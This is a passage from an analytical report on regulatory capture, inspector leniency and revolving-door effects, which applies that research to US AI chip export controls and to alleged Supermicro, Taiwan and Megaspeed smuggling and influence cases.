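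The records don't show which drivers paid bribes. To estimate how many did, Oliva used the centres with the least evidence of cheating to predict how many cars should have passed, and modelled how owners chose between an honest test, a bribe and a late fine. The model suggests that at least 9.6% of owners of older cars paid a bribe of about $20. An official test cost $16. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the bribe price is consistent with a 2002 newspaper investigation, in which reporters got a polluting car through six of seven centres for between $5 and $40.

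Oliva also estimated that ending the cheating and making repeat tests more expensive would prevent 1,443 tons of pollution and bring $1.5 million in benefits from fewer deaths, but would cost car owners $3.7 million. By this rough estimate, honest enforcement would have cost more than it was worth, which illustrates how the value of anti-corruption measures is limited by the value of the rule they protect.

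The donor cars show that an accurate measurement can be useless if nobody checks what was measured. An exporter could similarly send a laboratory slower chips than the ones it planned to ship. The January 2026 rule makes this harder by requiring the laboratory to choose its own sample from each batch, but someone also has to confirm that the batch it sampled is the one that leaves the country.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

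The wish to keep customers can corrupt a private inspector even without a bribe. In New York State, most garages that test car emissions also repair cars, and the state fixes the price of the test. A garage that passes a car that should fail gives up some immediate repair work but may keep the customer for years. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

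The study used 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to find out whether garages with more competitors were more lenient. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the share of cars that passed by around 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. This average effect is small, but the first competitor's effect was about three times as large.

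Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, and for its neighbourhood, because cars in busy areas might be in better condition. They also looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

The study also compared older and newer cars, which faced different rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults just before a test, but this also resets some of its internal checks. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older group and had almost no effect on the newer one. This supports the view that garages cheated, although older cars also have more faults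 for a lenient garage to overlook. The study cannot show which cars passed by fraud.

Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. They could not compete on price, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer customers. To catch cheats, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoking 66 garages' licences and suspending 109. Tougher standards may still achieve little while inspectors can manipulate the test. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports that a stricter emissions limit should have put some cars at risk of failing, but more than half of them passed as soon as it took effect.

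Approving more chip-testing laboratories to shorten queues could create the same problem unless BIS assigned and paid the laboratories centrally, as in the Gujarat experiment.

Large retailers and brands also use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what influences the auditors' findings. Hugill, Short and Toffel's 2021 summary covers nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when someone on the team had visited the factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer.

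The link between payment and reported violations fits the evidence from Gujarat, but innocent explanations are harder to rule out here. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed the problems an auditor found on an earlier visit. Fewer reported violations could mean a safer factory or a more lenient auditor. In Gujarat, researchers could tell the difference because they sent a second team to measure the same chimneys.

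The findings on training suggest that an inexperienced auditor may miss a violation even when no one has been bribed. The auditor's report would look the same as one from a corrupt auditor who hid the violation. Frequent staff rotation could make such mistakes more common.

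## What career data show about the revolving door

Government inspectors may hope to work one day for a company they inspect, much as a garage that passes a polluting car hopes the customer will come back. Under Becker and Stigler's honesty condition, such a job is like a bribe with almost no risk, because the official takes it after leaving government and so has no post to lose.

The prospect of an industry job can influence officials even if nobody proposes a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials can see whom companies have hired in the past and infer what might get them hired too. Whistleblower protection and scrutiny of meetings can deter bribery, but in this case there may be no agreement to uncover.

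Economists make opposite predictions about how the revolving door affects an official's decisions. The official might go easy on possible employers to win their favour, or might be strict with them to demonstrate skill and knowledge of the rules. Which is more likely depends on what the employer wants, as deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* A chip maker that struggles with complicated export rules has reason to hire a licensing officer who applied them expertly, and perhaps harshly. If it wants favourable treatment from BIS, it will prefer an officer who treated it favourably before and still has contacts there.

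### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matches just over a million patent decisions with the examiners' later jobs. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. Supervisors must approve examiners' decisions but rarely study them, so even junior examiners have a lot of discretion.

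Some examiners are lenient with everyone, and some law firms write better applications, so Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for both when comparing approval rates. For example, if 63% of all applications succeed, one examiner approves 60%, and one law firm succeeds with 70% of its applications, we would expect that examiner to approve about 67% of that firm's applications. If the examiner actually approves 75%, neither the examiner's general leniency nor the firm's general quality can explain the extra eight points.

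The examiners in the study approved applications from the firm that later hired them at a rate about 8.5 percentage points higher than this method would predict. The gap was as large as 11.9 points in less strict versions of the comparison. Examiners could not have produced it by picking a favourite firm's best applications, because the office assigns cases more or less at random within each specialist unit.

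The examiners were also lenient with firms that never hired them. Their approval rate was five percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might also have looked for work. This counts against the more innocent explanation that an examiner happened to receive several good applications from a firm, approved them, and applied for a job there because the firm had made a good impression. The favouritism towards future employers was about 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.

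Examiners who later left the patent office also approved more applications from firms near their old universities, in the areas where they tended to find jobs. They had chosen their universities before they handled any applications, so a good impression of a firm can't have caused this pattern. Examiners who stayed did not favour firms near their universities.

Examiners also appear to have applied lower standards to their future employers. The patents they granted to these firms received 21 to 27% fewer citations in later patents, and citations are a common measure of quality. If the firms had simply submitted better inventions, their patents should have received more citations.

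Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, object that studies of officials who have already left cannot easily separate cause from effect. Lenient behaviour might attract job offers that the official never sought, or firms might hire people who already shared their views. The link with hiring booms makes these explanations less likely for patent examiners, though it doesn't rule them out. In any case, a firm that rewards leniency gives other examiners a reason to be lenient.

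BIS could run the same test on its licensing officers, including those who join law firms that advise exporters. Officers who later leave for such jobs might handle 7% of its 30,500 applications a year, the same share as future patent practitioners handled in the patent data. If one in fifty of those applications came from the officer's future employer, there would be about 43 relevant cases a year. With an approval rate like the patent office's, one year's figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too wide to detect an effect of eight points. Ten years of data would narrow the margin to about five. US law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders could not run this test without the government's help.

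### Prosecutors and bank supervisors

The second prediction, that officials are strict in order to impress, fits the data better at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive.

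In cases that ended in damages, SEC lawyers who later left for private firms won more than their colleagues did, but their cases were no more or less likely to lead to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28% higher damages than those who joined a typical firm, and their cases were more likely to lead to both of those outcomes. These firms had the most to gain from favourable treatment by SEC lawyers, yet they hired lawyers who had been hard on their clients.

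Despite the favourable average, enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers who went to specialist firms if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts were probably worth more in those cases. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss an investigation that a lawyer dropped as a favour to a future employer. For BIS, the equivalent would be an end-use check that a specialist never requested.

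Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 online CVs to track the careers of US bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues see this as support for "regulatory schooling", the idea that regulators gain valuable knowledge by enforcing complicated rules. That could create a different problem, since regulators might favour rules so complex that banks have to hire former regulators to explain them.

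However, the study compares the numbers of job changes and enforcement actions in each state and year, and does not link a regulator's own decisions to a later job. Banks in trouble may need more compliance staff and still hire the most lenient regulators they can find. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

These results may differ because of the type of work. A lawsuit is public, so the defence lawyers can see how good the SEC's lawyer is. A patent examiner shows little skill by rejecting an application, but an approval pleases the firm that filed it. Approving export licences looks more like the patent examiner's job, while investigating smugglers looks more like the SEC lawyer's.

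### Two supervisors for the same bank

US banking rules offer an unusual chance to compare how lenient different regulators are. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's health. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Their leniency may have done harm, because banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later.

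Agarwal and colleagues compared states to look for reasons for state supervisors' leniency. Supervisors were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they were protecting jobs, as native-born deputy governors may have done in China's coal provinces. Supervisors were less lenient in states that had more experienced examiners and spent more of their budget on training.

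The revolving door did not seem to explain the leniency, since states where more examiners moved to jobs in finance were stricter. This is weak evidence that examiners were honest, though, because the study uses the same figure to measure how able a state's examiners were. A state with very able examiners could be strict overall even if a few of them did favours for future employers.

The comparison is still a useful model for chip controls. If two agencies took turns inspecting the same data centres on a fixed schedule, their results should be similar on average, and a lasting gap would show that one of them was too soft or too harsh. But the first agency should still visit as often as it would have alone. When US state and federal regulators began alternating their supervision of banks instead of supervising them simultaneously, banks got better ratings and supervision became more lenient.

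### The value of knowing the right person

Former officials can also influence decisions by lobbying old colleagues. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue they brought in fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

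The lobbyists still knew how the Senate worked after the senator left, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. It seems unlikely that the senator and the lobbyists were both losing influence anyway, because the revenue had not been falling beforehand, and Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a passage from the paper reporting the same sharp drop after unexpected departures. The other 76% of the revenue is harder to interpret because it could reflect expertise or friendships with people still in office.

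### Cooling-off periods

Governments usually respond to the revolving door with a *cooling-off period*, a time after leaving office when a former official may not do certain kinds of work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, US law permanently bars former officials from representing a private party in a specific matter they worked on in government. A two-year ban covers a broader range of issues.

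Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf and on representing or advising foreign entities. A former BIS official could still spend that year, for example, telling an American chip maker's lawyers what to write in a licence application, as long as someone else sent it.

The one-year ban applies only to officials paid above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used payroll records to see whether officials tried to stay below it. In 33 agencies, unusually many employees earned just under the threshold. The economists estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 in pay. Those who stayed just below the threshold were more likely to leave government later and, if they left, to go into lobbying.

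The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the limit only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers who were already above the limit, and so now faced a ban, increased their enforcement. This suggests that the hope of a private job had been holding them back, contrary to what deHaan and colleagues found on average. Both results could be right if the lawyers pursued their cases aggressively but filed fewer of them.

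The same economists built a model of officials' career choices to compare possible reforms, and *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports the results.

| Change in policy | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of government staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

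A longer ban achieves little in the model because officials can avoid it by keeping their pay below the limit. Better detection drives away more recruits than a longer ban does, but it reduces leniency about three times as much per recruit lost. These results come from simulations of the whole government, so BIS should not expect the same percentages.

Reviewing an officer's recent decisions after the officer leaves for an exporter or its law firm could improve detection. The review should include cases involving the new employer's competitors, since patent examiners also favoured other firms that might have hired them. It would cost little if it covered only a few departures a year. It would miss officers who helped a company without making a decision, for instance by letting a deadline pass.

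Studies of real bans also suggest that they discourage people from public service. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms, though these states may also differ in other ways. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared states as they adopted laws at different times and found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after adoption. An earlier version of that paper reported more uncontested elections and a particularly large decline among moderates and independents.

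A ban may sometimes discourage less capable people most. *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) found that losing access to politically connected jobs mattered most to people with less education and skill, who may have few other good options after politics. AI engineers have many options, but mostly at the companies a ban would put off limits, so a broad ban could still deter the engineers an agency most needs.

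### Movement between AI companies and government

Concern about AI companies' influence on their regulators predates the current chip rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews show what worried experts at the time but don't measure how much influence companies had.

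Several officials have since moved to the private sector. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test AI models, joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council while the Biden administration was tightening chip controls. Matthew Axelrod, formerly the head of export enforcement at BIS, joined the law firm Gibson Dunn. In the other direction, Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, and became the British prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. These moves alone do not show that anyone favoured a future employer.

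In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews, who was Deputy Secretary of Commerce from 2014 to 2017 and later ran government relations at the chip maker Intel. The deputy secretary is the second-highest official in the department, which contains BIS. Andrews left government more than five years before the 2022 chip controls, so the hope of this job can't have influenced how the department applied them. A cooling-off period of two or even five years would not have delayed the move. Any concern would be about access to former colleagues. The study of Senate lobbyists suggests that such access loses value as those colleagues leave, and the department's political leadership has changed three times since Andrews left, though career staff may have stayed longer.

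#### Hiring people who have built AI systems

Agencies that test AI models have a strong reason to hire from AI companies. Someone who has trained large models is more likely to notice that a company has submitted a weaker version for testing, or that a test fails to show what a model can do. Evidence from other fields suggests that industry experience need not make officials lenient. SEC lawyers who came from private law firms got similar results to their colleagues, although the comparison covered only 195 combinations of lawyers and cases. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) found stricter enforcement by senior federal regulators who had moved between the private and public sectors. Even the patent examiners who later left had a good record overall. Except for the patents they granted to possible employers, their patents received about 6 to 9% more citations than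 those of other examiners.

The AI industry has fewer employers than these fields. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A tester who delays a release at one of them may lose a large share of their potential employers. Testers who used to work at a company they now judge may also own shares in it, and would then profit from its success.

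An agency can reduce these conflicts by making new staff sell such shares and by keeping them away from cases involving a former employer. The second measure is harder for a small team. If a team has six testers, two from each of three companies, only four can work on any one company's model, and the two who know its systems best have to stay out. Those two could still help design tests that apply to every company, while colleagues without ties to the company run them and an official outside the team decides on the result.

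## What the AI chip smuggling prosecutions show about insiders

Research on the revolving door relies on statistics, because an official who favours a future employer rarely leaves other evidence. Smuggling prosecutions are few, but they describe in detail how people got past each check. In the biggest AI chip cases so far, the accused mostly worked for or with the companies that made and sold the servers. Most of the details are prosecutors' allegations that no court has tested, although one defendant has pleaded guilty.

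### Supermicro and its customer in Southeast Asia

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a California company that builds servers containing Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the three deceived the company.

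According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro sent the servers to its site in Taiwan and then on to the company. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

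The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. New US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw had texted an executive at the buyer in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

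#### The holds and the "friendly" auditor

Supermicro's compliance team had to approve these sales, and the defendants allegedly gave it false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. As the orders grew, the team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed.

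A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) saw "serious compliance failures" at Supermicro. But if prosecutors are right about the holds, the compliance team noticed a problem and lacked the power to keep the shipments stopped when a founder who sat on the company's board opposed it. Investigators in the Illinois licence scandal had a similar problem when their own boss closed the inquiry into Guzman's licence.

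Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to carry out an audit in late 2024. He also allegedly helped to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers. The published accounts mention no payment to the auditor, and Chang may not have needed to offer one. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were lenient when the plants they inspected could choose them, and here a manager with an interest in the sale allegedly chose the auditor.

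#### Replica servers

Supermicro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers were in China by then, and that Sun and Chang therefore filled the buyer's warehouses with "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work. Sun allegedly said the job would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. The audit recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses. Gerut reports that a Supermicro compliance worker was meanwhile off site "enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense.

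The replicas might also have fooled an honest auditor who only counted boxes. They served the same purpose as the donor cars in Mexico City's emissions tests. Exposing them required switching the servers on or using software that verifies a working chip's location.

In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to check on the servers. Sun and another broker allegedly brought the replicas out again and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions under the name "Michael", posing as an employee of the buyer's law firm.

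Prosecutors do not accuse the BIS officer of anything. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, cameras filmed the relabelling on the eve of the inspection, so Sun evidently knew about the visit in advance. A surprise visit would have made the relabelling harder, but BIS often needs the buyer's cooperation to enter the site. An inspector's photographs of the stickers would have seemed to prove that the servers were in the warehouse. A serial number read electronically from a running chip is harder to fake than a sticker.

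#### Reviews by the board

Supermicro's board also looked into the company's exports in 2024, after its outside auditor resigned. A director, Susie Giordano, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around the rules. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) points out that, by the prosecutors' dates, the scheme was already under way and Liaw sat on the same board. Eleven transactions are a small sample, and a paperwork review would probably have missed a sale with well-forged documents.

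A second investigation, led by independent directors with outside lawyers and forensic accountants, ended in August 2026. The investigators found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged smuggling. Supermicro dismissed or disciplined some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules, but published few details of the findings.

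The company had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to sending computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three government bodies and set up an export control programme. Prosecutors called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". None of the founders faced charges in that case.

If the alleged messages between the defendants are genuine, other people's arrests worried the group but did not deter it, even though the most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. In March 2025 an executive at the Southeast Asian company sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and Liaw replied with a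 row of sobbing-face emojis.

#### What the contractor admitted and the co-founder denies

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors that, EconoTimes reports, obliges Sun to testify if they ask. Sentencing is due in September 2027.

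Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The subpoena might produce documents useful to the defence. The trial date may have moved again, since EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

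Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not establish who else joined it. The claims about the holds and the friendly auditor mainly concern Liaw and Chang, and neither has admitted anything. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers will no doubt argue that he has a reason to help the prosecution because he is awaiting sentence.

### The Taiwan indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over exports to China of Supermicro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan put the number at eight. The accused include two people from Supermicro and a senior manager at Nvidia. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips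 to China* (2026).

Prosecutors say a Taiwanese technology company worked with a distributor and with sales staff at the manufacturer, Supermicro, to order 130 servers. Epoch Times' *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (2026) reports that false papers led Supermicro to believe the buyer would install the servers in Taiwan. Some of the defendants also allegedly built fake websites.

According to the prosecutors, company staff must visit the customer's site when an order exceeds eight high-end AI servers, and this sale was 16 times that size. Staff did visit, but nobody flagged that the site could not run the servers. The Nvidia manager then allegedly reported that verification was complete. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips.

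The visit should have been hard to get wrong, because the power company could have confirmed whether the building had enough electricity for 130 AI servers. But a report of only "verification complete" gives a manager nothing to check. If the rule had required the visitor to record the site's electrical capacity, a false report would have had to include a false number, which someone else could later compare with the power company's records.

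#### The customs checks

Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly from Taiwan. Customs stopped the other 56, which are still in Taiwan.

Customs officers, unlike the sales staff, earned nothing from the sale, which may be one reason their check worked where the site visit had failed. The check was still far from reliable, since 16 servers had gone straight to the country the controls were meant to keep them from. The case also doesn't show that customs catches 56 of every 130 servers, because there might have been no case to report if officers had stopped none of them.

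#### Why prosecutors charged breach of trust and forgery

Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges of breach of trust and forgery because they enforce Taiwan's laws, which do not include the American licence requirement. Breach of trust applies to people who manage someone else's affairs and harm that party by violating their duty. The prosecutors allege that insiders deceived Supermicro into agreeing to a sale inside Taiwan. The forgery charge is based on the false papers.

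This approach suits cases in which an insider betrays an employer. It would work less well if the employer's leaders had known where the servers were going, because it would be hard to say whose trust the insider had broken. The penalties are also lighter than in America. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager.

The prosecutors' allegations against the manager have not been proven in court. Nvidia said it would help the authorities resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of two of its former employees.

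### When the seller runs the checks

In both cases, companies that stood to profit from the sale carried out most of the checks. Their compliance staff are in much the same position as a New York garage that tests its own customers' cars. Refusing a sale costs the employer money immediately, while a bad sale may never be discovered. A sales manager may earn a bonus for a large order, so a smuggler can sometimes get the manager's help without paying a bribe.

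According to Dent (2026), *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials have reportedly also found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. On 30 November Nvidia said it would create a new compliance post that reports to the chief executive and the board. This could help in a case like the Taiwanese one, where the manager who allegedly vouched for the customer ranked well below the chief executive and the board. It would help less in a case like Supermicro's, where one of the accused sat on the board.

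BIS could protect compliance staff from senior colleagues by requiring companies to report every hold on a shipment of advanced chips, including who lifts it and why. An executive who wanted to override the compliance team would then have to leave a record with the government. But companies might tell their staff to place fewer holds to avoid attention. BIS could limit this by comparing how often different sellers place holds on similar customers. A seller with many new buyers in high-risk countries and no holds would be a good candidate for an audit.

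A seller could also bar anyone who earns money from the account from choosing the auditor. In the Supermicro case, that would have made it harder for the manager of the Taiwan office to arrange for a friendly auditor, but it would not have exposed the replicas unless the new auditor had insisted on seeing the servers run.

### A company owner in California

A smuggler who owns the company placing the order doesn't need to get past its compliance department. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that he used false paperwork and sent the servers through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). An FBI official said that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. No court has yet tested these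 allegations.

When the buyer's owner is the suspect, a second signature or a whistleblower hotline inside that company is of little use. That leaves checks by its suppliers, its bank, customs and BIS.

### No official charged so far

A search of news reports in December 2026 found no licensing or customs official charged with taking a bribe in an AI chip case. Such a case could still exist, because courts sometimes keep charges sealed and a local prosecution in Southeast Asia might get little attention abroad. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases and mentions no official among them.

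One explanation is that smugglers did not need a corrupt official. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors said that exports to these countries did not require a licence at the time. There was therefore no licensing officer to bribe. False labels can fool an honest customs officer, and replicas may fool an honest inspector. Deception is also safer than bribery, because an official who turns down a bribe may report it.

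The lack of bribery charges under the old rules is weak evidence about how officials will behave under the new ones, because stricter controls could lead more smugglers to try bribery. Under the November 2026 rule, most sales to Malaysia and Singapore need a licence, so smugglers who once had to convince only the seller may now have to get past a BIS officer as well. If inspectors also start switching servers on, replicas will no longer fool them, and smugglers will have more reason to try bribing them for a clean report.

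### Only the caught schemes appear

Officials could also be absent from these cases because collusive bribes are so hard to uncover. Suppose that smugglers ran 40 large schemes, half with the help of a company insider and half with a bribed official, and that investigators uncovered 30% of the first kind but only 2% of the second. On average, they would bring six cases against company insiders, yet there would be about a two-in-three chance that no official was charged. These percentages are invented, as the real ones are unknown.

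Schemes that get caught are probably also larger and less careful than the rest. The alleged Supermicro scheme lasted about two years, needed around 100 people to stage one audit, and left behind text messages and camera footage. A group that sent 20 servers a year through one trusted employee would leave much less evidence. Prosecutors also choose cases they can prove, and even then a judge may exclude important evidence, as happened in one of the five American cases. The count also omits suspicions that have not led to charges, such as those about Megaspeed.

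We therefore cannot infer from the prosecutions what share of smuggling involves insiders, or which checks fail most often. The prosecutions also provide little evidence about checks that worked early, because smugglers seldom end up in court if a compliance manager refuses their order at the start. The cases can still show how particular checks fail. If the allegations are true, one auditor counted 2,107 servers that could not be switched on, and a visitor to a site in Taiwan did not report that the site lacked the means to run the servers its owner had ordered.

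## Personal ties and political influence in chip licensing

A smuggler does not need to bribe an inspector if someone more senior will slow an investigation or approve a sale. Two disputes have raised this possibility. In the first, a lawyer for Nvidia contacted officials investigating one of Nvidia's customers. In the second, the United States agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a very large number of AI chips after an Emirati royal's firm invested in a company part-owned by President Trump's family. No court has found that anyone broke the law in either case.

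### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company that appeared to have fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had been running its own inquiry since February into suspected false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export rules.

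The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarises Teter's sworn account of how Nvidia became involved. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and two other executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singaporean inquiry. Teter heard about the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Megaspeed's side and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement staff. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

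The New York Times reported the staff's account in November 2026, relying on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out the newspaper's timeline. In August 2025, Teter emailed BIS officials that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The officials declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", a phrase the department has since used to defend its conduct. Later that year, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and the case moved there.

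These accounts do not show that Nvidia's emails caused the pause. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to hold off so that its interviews don't interfere with a criminal case. The joint statement says that the Justice Department took the lead after the June check, but it gives no date. If the handover came before August, the emails can't have caused it. If it came later, the department's request should show who asked for it and why.

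The contact could have done some harm even if it didn't stop anything. Teter testified that he told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview*, 2026). A suspect can learn something even from a refusal to talk, such as which office has the case. However, Megaspeed had known since at least June that BIS was interested in it.

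Nvidia also had an ordinary business reason to ask, because Megaspeed was a large customer and BIS had requested Nvidia's own records. But Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had a personal relationship, and the committee asked Teter whether his chief executive had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to her. Teter said one "must consider the possibility". He believes Jensen Huang withheld information from him, and his suspicion does not establish Jensen Huang's motive.

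#### When Nvidia stopped selling

Official and sworn accounts differ on when Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The joint statement gives the date as June 2025, but Teter says he ordered this in October, after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia inspect its sites in Malaysia. He also testified that he told Jensen Huang "right away", while Huang said under oath that he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

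The four-month difference matters because Megaspeed could have kept buying during that time. Even after October, the block may have been incomplete. Nvidia doesn't automatically tell server makers when it bars a customer, so a barred company could try to buy the same chips from one of them.

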